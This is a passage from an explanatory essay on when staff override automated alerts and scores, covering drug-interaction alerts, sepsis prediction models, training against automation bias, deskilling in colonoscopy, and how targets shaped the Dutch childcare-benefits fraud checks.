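A call to the Allegheny hotline, including the written report, took 25 to 35 minutes on average. The Douglas County teams averaged about 12 minutes per report, though some discussions lasted only one minute. None of these studies varied the time available, so they can't show how much time staff need to catch an error. As a rough estimate, at Douglas County's average pace, a team would need a little over five hours per 100 reports to re-examine the 26 disagreements in the example, compared with 20 hours to re-examine all 100 reports.

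## What clinical alerts show when overriding is easy

Doctors can usually dismiss a drug-safety warning with a click, and they dismiss most of them. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report that carried the mandatory flag. Hospitals have long experience of what happens when an override takes almost no effort.

### How often doctors dismiss drug alerts

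When a doctor orders a drug by computer, software compares the order with the patient's record and alerts the doctor to allergies, unsafe doses and dangerous combinations. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of them, depending on the study.

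A rate that high could mean careless doctors or useless alerts. In most of the studies, pharmacists and doctors reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate, which is roughly override precision, ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, it was at least 63.4% in every study that judged them. For alerts about drugs that are risky in old age, it was at most 57%.

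Judgments about whether an override was appropriate depend heavily on who sets the standard. Three of the studies examined drug-interaction alerts in intensive care. Reviewers approved 82% of the overrides in one, 84% in another, and none in the third. Where researchers checked, reviewers within a study nearly always agreed, but each team had written its own criteria. Differences in the software or the criteria are at least as likely to explain the third result as recklessness among that unit's doctors.

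*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the system screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians there still overrode 60% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Reviewers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. If that sample were typical, every 100 alerts would break down like this:

- clinicians accepted 40
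- they rightly overrode 41
- they wrongly overrode 19

The true number of inappropriate overrides may be lower, because the researchers sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. But more than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a sixth exposed them to heart damage.

Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked at whether patients were harmed, and the review lists all five as finding more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides. Reviewers concentrated on alerts that doctors had overridden, so nobody knows how often doctors followed an alert they should have rejected.

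Doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts included that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Someone then has to do the monitoring. Prior tolerance is often already in the record, where better software could have checked for it before interrupting anyone.

Many doctors override alerts without giving a reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two Saudi hospitals whose software produced 4.4 million alerts. Staff overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% they recorded no reason. Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs, and at that rate it is hard to see how staff could have done otherwise.

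### A shift with a mostly wrong alert

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found that about one in 25 alerts was correct for a model in use at hundreds of American hospitals. At that rate, a doctor covering several wards overnight who gets 25 sepsis alerts in a 12-hour shift would get one correct alert on average.

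She spends ten minutes on the first alert, opening the chart, reading the latest blood results and walking to the patient's bed, and finds nothing wrong. The second and third alerts go the same way. Checking all 25 like this would take more than four hours, and she has other patients to see. By midnight she is reading only the name and the temperature. By three in the morning she is closing alerts without opening the chart, and the alert for the patient who really has sepsis looks like all the others.

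Her experience gives her little reason to change. If each alert is independently right 4% of the time, the chance that the first ten are all false is 0.96^10, or about 66%. The chance that all 25 are false is about 36%, so on more than a third of her shifts she would find nobody with sepsis even if she checked every alert perfectly.

If she dismissed all 25 alerts unread and one was right, her record would look excellent. Her override precision would be 96% and her catch rate 100%, far better than either worker in the earlier example with 1,000 flags. But by the break-even rule for overrides, dismissing alerts unread at that precision is justified only if missing a case of sepsis does less harm than 24 needless checks, which take four hours of a doctor's time. Few people would risk a life to save four hours. Yet those hours would come from other patients, some of them also seriously ill,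 so telling her to concentrate harder does not solve the problem.

The Associated Press reports that hospital software sometimes flags a patient's bowel movement as an emergency. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse who had to follow a sepsis alert she thought was wrong, said false alarms were so frequent that it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate.

### A block that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

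A hospital worried about dismissed alerts can make them harder to dismiss without imposing a full hard stop. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, calls one such alert a "nearly hard stop". It blocks the order unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it.

Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two Pennsylvania hospitals in 2006 and 2007 (published in 2010). They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom and Schinnar describe the design in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011). The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered the second drug saw a message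 that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. The doctor could get past it by telephoning the pharmacy or by entering one particular reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. In the other group, a pharmacist telephoned the doctor about the risk, which was the hospital's normal practice.

Clinicians who saw the block refrained from reordering the drug for at least ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared in the comparison group. The block's effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

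The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful alert. It later stopped the trial early because the block had interfered with necessary treatment for four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered alerts in the other group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. None of the four came to harm as a result, according to Penn Medicine.

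The trial's main measure could not detect this problem because it recorded a success whenever a doctor did not reorder the drug, even if the patient needed it. The alert's wording may also have contributed to the delays. It told doctors ordering the antibiotic to call the pharmacy if the need was urgent, but told doctors ordering warfarin only to stop the antibiotic. Two of the four delays involved warfarin.

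Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more good than harm, because nobody had checked how many of the patients who received both drugs later bled. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

### Two sepsis models and their successors

A doctor who sees a drug interaction alert knows which two drugs caused it. A sepsis model combines many readings into one score, so it is harder for a doctor to judge whether to follow a warning, and more important for the hospital to know how often the model is right.

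Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. It raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Staff had to deal with many false alarms and could not assume that a patient without an alert was free of sepsis.

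A year later, a study of another model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), had much more encouraging results. Johns Hopkins researchers followed 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged at five hospitals before they received antibiotics. Adjusted for how sick patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. In a companion study, clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. They may have evaluated so many because an alert had a fair chance of being right.

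The TREWS result is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognize, or when the ward was quiet, and either could improve survival even if the software had no effect. The comparison with Epic is also imprecise, because a doctor's confirmation doesn't prove that an alert was right.

Later research has confirmed the problems with Epic's first model. Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such models by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the average from outside tests at 0.65, while Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. Results varied widely between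 hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites test results from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each system had tuned the model to its own patients. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site. It typically flagged patients 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

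A better model can still produce mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. At the University of Michigan, the results for every 1,000 patients work out roughly as follows:

- 41 develop sepsis, and the model flags 25 of them
- 959 do not, and the model flags 163 of them

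Only 25 of the 188 flagged patients, or 13%, had sepsis. The share was higher at the other three sites, but never above 26%. Individual alerts are even less accurate, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

Even so, alerts that are usually wrong may save lives if staff respond to them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies of various alert systems and finds a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. The alerts may not have caused the difference, because hospitals that install one may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether Epic's new version reduced deaths. Epic told Scientific American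 that studies in clinical settings had found its sepsis model improved outcomes.

### Who may dismiss an alert

A doctor who dismisses a drug alert is usually keeping an order she wrote herself, but a nurse who disregards a sepsis alert may be departing from a protocol, a set of steps the hospital approved in advance. That is why Beebe believed she needed a physician's permission, and why Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a dialysis patient led to an argument.

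Hospitals have reasons for this difference. Sepsis can kill quickly, and a protocol can let a nurse start tests and treatment without waiting for a doctor. If nurses could cancel the protocol on a hunch, some septic patients would wait longer for antibiotics. But the rule also makes a nurse who has just examined the patient ask permission from a doctor who hasn't. A busy doctor may take a long time to answer, and meanwhile the nurse has to choose between following an order she thinks is dangerous and risking discipline.

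There is little good evidence on how often nurses are right when they disagree with an alert. One small example comes from Beebe's hospital, UC Davis, which in 2023 began trying out the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, a union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion beforehand. Managers suggested that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain. She objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the device measured. She says the alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis dropped the device after about a year. The hospital had run it alongside its existing monitors, which allowed it to compare the two. It says only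 that the alerts offered no clear advantage.

Nurses may have even less say over software that organizes their work. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines several nurses' experiences. She arrives for a shift she had asked not to work, having looked all week for someone who could override the scheduling system and found nobody. Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors.

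The Chinese financial news service Gelonghui reports in *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026) that Wells and Park held focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60, all members of National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't say how common these experiences are. In the union's larger 2024 survey, 60% of the nurses surveyed did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, according to Advisory Board (2024), a health care research firm.

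The AI Now report includes Timpani, a scheduling tool that the hospital chain HCA developed with the software company Palantir and has introduced at about 130 of its 190 locations. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarizes a Wired investigation. Amber Retzloff, a critical-care nurse in Florida and a union leader, said she had requested 50 specific shifts over four months and got a different one more than half the time. On some recent shifts, all four of her colleagues were junior, and she delayed care for the sickest patients to guide those colleagues through milder cases.

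HCA replies that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. It also says that the tool's effectiveness can't be judged from the opinions of 16 union members, and that Timpani has saved nurse managers a lot of time. HCA's account and Retzloff's can both be true. A manager may have full authority to change a schedule while the nurses who have to work it have none, and a manager who values the time she saves may not change it often. A bad schedule can also weaken other checks on the ward, because an inexperienced or overstretched nurse is less likely to notice when a clinical alert is wrong.

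Some people who build these tools want nurses to have more influence. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that he staffed his team with doctors until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises asking nurses first and believing the nurse if a doctor and a nurse disagree. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool that predicts which patients will get bedsores. The hospital says staff use it widely, partly because she trains her colleagues. Suchi Saria, who led development of TREWS, thinks an alert should identify the signals that triggered it. That would have helped Beebe judge her patient's sepsis alert.

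### Where to put the friction

*Friction* is designers' term for the effort that software adds to an action. A click adds almost none, a written reason adds some, and a phone call to the pharmacy adds a lot. Friction discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, so it is hard to decide which alerts should have it.

Take 100 patients whose prescriptions trigger a block. Suppose it prevents a harmful combination in w of them and delays necessary treatment in d of them. If each prevented combination avoids an expected harm H and each delay causes an expected harm D, the block is worthwhile when

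wH > dD.

In the Pennsylvania trial, d was about 8. If w had hypothetically been 30, the block would have done more good than harm unless a delay was nearly four times as harmful as the combination. H and D would be hard to estimate, but a hospital can still reserve blocks for mistakes where H is very large. It can also reduce d by blocking only orders that are almost never justified or by making exceptions quick.

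After his trial, Strom similarly told HCPLive that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Hardly any pregnant patients need the drug, so a block would delay very little necessary treatment. For a drug combination that some patients do need, a hospital could have a pharmacist whom doctors can call at any hour and who can release the order during the call.

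Most other alerts need less friction, and many could disappear. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with the types that doctors usually override for good reason, such as duplicate drug and allergy warnings. But switching off a whole category would be risky. Suppose doctors override 80% of 1,000 allergy alerts, and 95% of those overrides are right. Removing the category would spare them 760 useless interruptions but would also lose the 200 warnings they accepted. In the Saudi hospitals, allergy alerts were also among those that staff most often overrode wrongly. It would be safer to remove only the alerts that a known fact makes pointless, such as an allergy warning for a drug the patient has recently taken without a reaction.

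Someone who reads the reasons doctors enter could identify those facts. If hundreds of doctors write that the patient has tolerated a drug before, a pharmacist can ask the software team to check for that automatically. If they write that they will monitor the patient, the system could offer to order the blood test. When doctors must enter a reason but nobody reads it, they only learn which menu option is quickest to click.

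Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that doing this for eight hours after a sepsis alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. They suggest that a quick check by a bedside nurse could help identify the real cases. If each check took two minutes, finding one case within the 12-hour window would take 42 to 70 minutes of nursing time. But the check would not filter out false alerts if the nurse had to follow the protocol regardless of the result.

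For a patient like Hart's, a blood test is far less risky than a large volume of fluid, so she doesn't need the power to cancel the whole protocol. A hospital could require the blood test after every alert that a nurse can't rule out, but let any nurse hold the fluids for a stated reason until a doctor comes to the bedside. Limiting the hold to a few minutes would keep a mistaken one from doing much damage.

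## Whether training helps staff disagree with the system

A nurse with the authority to hold a treatment still has to tell a bad alert from a good one. Her employer can try to teach her this by explaining how the tool works, warning her about automation bias, letting her practice on cases where the tool fails, or telling her how her past overrides turned out.

A course can also make staff more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. Suppose a worker handles 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and overrides 40 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. This leaves 90 errors, made up of the 60 wrong outputs she accepted and the 30 right ones she overrode. After a course on the dangers of AI, she also rejects, more or less at random, a fifth of the outputs she would have accepted. She now catches 52% of the wrong outputs instead of 40%, but the total number of errors rises to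 252 because she overrides another 174 correct outputs.

Agreeing with the system doesn't necessarily show good judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well, but they are only complying with it. A fair test of training therefore has to include both right and wrong outputs and count the mistakes people make with each.

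### Knowing how the tool works

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

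Physicians who received the flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was free of errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice must have been about twice as large, or 23 to 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

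The trial shows that physicians were still vulnerable to ChatGPT-4o's mistakes after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because everyone in it had taken the course. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that gives physicians fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

People can also know that a tool is fallible and follow it anyway. The psychologist Linda Skitka tested this with simulated flight tasks for a NASA report, *Automation*. She told students that an automated aid might give faulty information but that their other instruments were always accurate. Six times, the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted. The students followed these recommendations 3.9 times on average, and only one student never followed any.

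The participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Teaching them the real error rate would, if anything, have given them a reason to trust it more. Their error was failing to act on the instruments while they were also using a joystick to track a moving target.

### Warnings about automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

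Training people about automation bias seems to reduce only some errors. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues found that such training reduced commission errors (following a wrong output) but not omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). Adding a second crew member didn't reduce either type of error.

One likely reason is that people can check a wrong instruction, but a missing alarm gives them nothing to check. To catch an omission, they have to keep searching even though the system indicates that nothing is wrong. Radiologists seem to search less in that situation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, and eye tracking showed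 that they examined those images less.

### Practicing on failures

Warning staff that a system can fail seems to work less well than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, who supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. Half then practiced with an aid that detected all ten faults. The others practiced with one that missed two, and the experimenter gave feedback on how well they had detected faults.

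In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had practiced with failures. When the aid next failed to report a fault, 22% and 18% missed it, respectively. Experiencing one failure during the test apparently helped the warned students nearly as much as practice had helped the others.

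Practice with missed faults did not protect students from a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had practiced on wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch more closely for faults the aid had missed. A hospital that trains nurses only on false sepsis alerts therefore shouldn't expect them to notice more of the patients its software fails to flag.

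The benefit may also wear off quickly. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session and gave all of them one at the end. Only 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. But nearly all of that difference came from students who had seen just five correct diagnoses in between. In that group, none of the students who had seen the early error followed the final one, compared with six of those who had not. Among students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were two and three.

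These numbers are too small to show how fast the effect fades, but students who had seen the early failure checked slightly more of the relevant readings throughout the two-hour session (97% compared with 92%). Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, and four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. Software that makes a caseworker open a file before accepting a score can't ensure that she thinks about what is in it.

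Some introductions to AI show people only correct outputs. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that wrong AI suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists. The experiment began with ten practice mammograms, and the AI's suggestion was correct on all ten, according to HealthDay (2023). Nobody practiced on a set that included errors, so the experiment can't show how much the practice round contributed to the radiologists' mistakes. But a product demonstration that includes only successes could also teach staff to expect the system to be right.

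*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

### Feedback on past overrides

Staff can learn from practice cases what failures look like, but they need feedback to learn how good their own overrides are. Hoffman and colleagues suggested giving hiring managers more feedback but did not test the idea. Bahner and colleagues gave students feedback during training, so some of the benefit they attribute to practice may have come from the feedback.

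Feedback from ordinary audits may arrive too slowly to teach staff much. Suppose a caseworker handles 20 outputs a day and 2% are wrong, so she meets a wrong one about every two and a half working days. If auditors review 5% of her decisions, she will get feedback on a wrong output about every 50 working days. By then she may not remember the case. An office could give her faster feedback by including invented cases, for which the right answers are known, in her training.

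Feedback about a single dramatic failure could also do harm by leading a team to start overriding a tool that is usually right. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust in the aid dropped sharply after one error and had not fully recovered after many correct diagnoses. Telling the team how often the tool is wrong in similar cases would help.

This evidence suggests that practicing on failures helps people catch more of them, at least for a short time and for the kind of failure they practiced on. Warnings about automation bias may help people catch wrong recommendations, but not problems the system misses. It is less clear whether either improves decisions overall. Neither Bahner's team nor Reichenbach's measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so some of the improvement could have come from students becoming more suspicious of the system in general.

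These experiments also used simulations or written cases, and none followed trained staff back to their jobs. An employer could fill part of that gap by training a random half of its staff, then testing everyone on the same set of past cases, which would have known outcomes and include some wrong outputs from the system. Repeating the test six months later would show whether the effect of the training had lasted.

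### Answering before seeing the output

Instead of training people, some researchers try to change how they use the output. A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. They found that the forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. Working out an answer first can also take much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

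Even after recording a correct answer, people may drop it when they see a wrong one from the AI, as the pathology experts who estimated tumor cells sometimes did.

Hiding the AI's answers altogether also has a drawback, because seeing them can improve accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 difficult questions and found that showing people the model's top two answers improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance. The paper treats this pattern as a sign of overreliance, although people shown the wrong answers did no worse than people working alone.

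Under the other method, people answered parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. This avoided the lopsided pattern and kept them from relying too much on the AI, but it also deprived them of useful advice. On questions the AI had answered correctly, they were 25 points less accurate than people who saw its top two answers, which puts them about 8 points below people who had no help.

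Adding more prompts to think doesn't necessarily help people spot an AI's errors. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed plans and drafts written by an AI, some containing planted errors. Those prompted to examine the plan's assumptions judged most accurately whether it contained errors. People who also got what-if questions did less well, and those who got only the what-if questions did slightly worse than people with no prompts. Most differences in how often people accepted flawed drafts were small enough to be due to chance. Employers should therefore test a prompt before requiring staff to answer it routinely.

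### Losing the skill to disagree

Staff who can catch errors may lose that ability if they always work with the system. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland raised this possibility. Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they look.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centers that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, the tool was on for some examinations and off for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at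 least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be about 2 to 10 percentage points.

The doctors may have become less attentive, but the patients also changed. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the two groups of patients probably still differed after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou also notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the instrument. If they hurried, they could have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

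The decline is harder to interpret because doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI on, in 25.3% of examinations, than they had before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with the unaided performance of doctors whose skills had already been weakened by using AI. But detection would also fall both with and without AI if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, which matter more for cancer, hardly changed.

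A longer study found no such decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues compared 4,712 matched patients at one center between 2021 and 2023. Half of the examination rooms had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who already had high detection rates improved, and the others neither improved nor declined. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system. The study also excluded examinations by novices, who may be most at risk.

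In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling regular work with the AI switched off, and they want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI in almost half of their examinations after its introduction. If they really lost skill within three months, switching the software off for some patients was not enough to prevent it. Doctors might also need feedback on what they missed. Budzyń and colleagues replied to the letters that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

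Patients may be better off with the tool even if staff lose some of their skill at working without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The share of examinations that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities that received AI devices and fell slightly at other facilities.

An editorial published with that study raises a different concern, that trainees may never develop the skill. Their weaknesses could go unnoticed until they have to work without the device. A hospital could find those weaknesses sooner by testing trainees without AI before it lets them work unsupervised.

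## How targets and blame discourage overrides

A worker who can tell that a flag is wrong may still let it stand. Overriding it takes effort, and she can be held responsible if she turns out to be mistaken. If she follows a flag that proves wrong, she can say she did what the system recommended.

### The worker's calculation

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let q be the worker's estimate of the chance that a flag is wrong. Let A be the blame she expects for overriding a flag that turns out to be right, and B the blame she expects for following one that turns out to be wrong. Blame includes anything that hurts her at work, from a reprimand to missing an accuracy target like those content moderators have. Let e be the effort of overriding, such as filling in a form.

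- If she follows the flag, her expected cost is qB.
- If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − q)A + e.

If she cares only about protecting herself, she overrides when the second cost is lower than the first, which happens when

q > (A + e) / (A + B).

Suppose a worker would receive 9 units of blame for wrongly overriding an AI flag and 1 unit for wrongly following it, and the effort of overriding is as unwelcome to her as 0.5 units of blame. Overriding is then worthwhile for her only if she is at least 95% sure that the flag is wrong. If the blame were equal and overriding took no effort, 50% would be enough.

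Her employer should want a different threshold, which by the earlier break-even rule is L / (G + L), where L is the loss from a wrong override and G is the gain from a right one. The two thresholds are equal if overriding takes no effort and A / B = L / G. If L and G are equal, the employer should want her to override when she thinks a flag is at least 50% likely to be wrong, but a worker with a threshold of 95% will follow a flag she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong. In the log she looks the same as a colleague with automation bias, but training that might cure the colleague won't change what she does.

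If e is larger than B, she will never override, even when she is certain the system is wrong, because she would lose e by overriding and only B by following. In an office where managers never blame anyone for following the system, having to fill in a short form to override is enough to stop her.

The imbalance can also favor overriding. If A = 1, B = 9 and overriding takes no effort, she will override any flag she thinks is more than 10% likely to be wrong, including many that are correct.

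Most workers also care about the people whose cases they decide. If a worker minds the harm from a wrong flag as much as nine units of blame, her B rises from 1 to 10 and her threshold falls from 95% to 50%. Colleen Taylor, who kept objecting to false debts under Robodebt, clearly cared a great deal, but an employer can't count on hiring only people like her.

### Dutch fraud checks that had to pay for themselves

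The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the authority adopted in 2013. Its developers compared past applications that had proved correct with others that had not. The model then scored each new application on several dozen risk factors, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones. The software approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, but the Dutch data protection authority had already found the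 practice discriminatory.

The official who reviewed a file did not learn why it had scored so high. To clear a parent, she presumably had to make sure nothing was wrong, which takes longer than checking one suspicious detail. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected the file, so she was also deciding whether to restart them.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes a "business case" that gave the benefits department €25 million a year for extra checks. The department had to recoup that sum every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly, so an official who cleared a parent did not help it meet that target.

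The target also took staff away from correcting mistakes. When Agaath Cleyndert became the department's director in December 2018, one of her first decisions was to postpone 1,950 parents' objections by six weeks. The department had moved the staff who should have handled them to checking work, so that it could complete the business case.

This is good evidence of pressure on the department but weaker evidence of pressure on individual officials. The inquiry did not establish whether caseworkers had personal quotas or what happened to those who cleared many files, because Parliament had told it to concentrate on ministers and top officials. Gerard Blankestijn, Cleyndert's predecessor, testified that the savings came from regular work, such as turning down people who had no entitlement. He also said employees were under great pressure to tackle fraud.

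Officials probably had little to fear from upholding a wrong flag, so B in the model was close to zero. The department often failed to tell parents which document was missing, which made it hard for them to object. Its reviews of objections were slow and were not independent of the official who had made the first decision. Parents who went to court often lost. An official who wrongly stopped an allowance might therefore not hear about the mistake for years, if ever.

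### A year's allowance for one mistake

When the authority found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's contribution, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. Dutch officials called this the "all or nothing" approach.

The allowance can cover up to 96% of childcare costs for a low-income parent. If her childcare costs €10,000 a year, she receives €9,600 and must pay the other €400 herself. If she paid only €300 and the authority based her allowance on the €9,900 the provider received, she would be entitled to €9,504 and would have to repay €96. Under the all-or-nothing approach, she would have had to repay the full €9,600. A high-income parent, whose allowance covers a third of the cost, would have had to repay about €3,333 for the same mistake.

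The approach also made the savings target easier to reach. If every case were like hers, the department would need about 260,000 proportionate corrections to recoup €25 million, but only about 2,600 full recoveries. The target gave the department a reason to keep the approach, but it can't have been the original reason, because the authority chose the approach in 2009, four years before the business case.

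A parent who could not afford the debt could ask for a repayment plan based on her means. The authority refused if it thought malice or gross negligence had caused the debt, and she had to repay the full amount in 24 equal monthly installments, or €400 a month in this example. It labeled between 25,000 and 35,000 people this way from 2012 to 2019. A later random check found the label unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases. That figure includes cases where officials had failed to record their reasons or tell the parent what they were, so it does not show that 94% of these parents were blameless.

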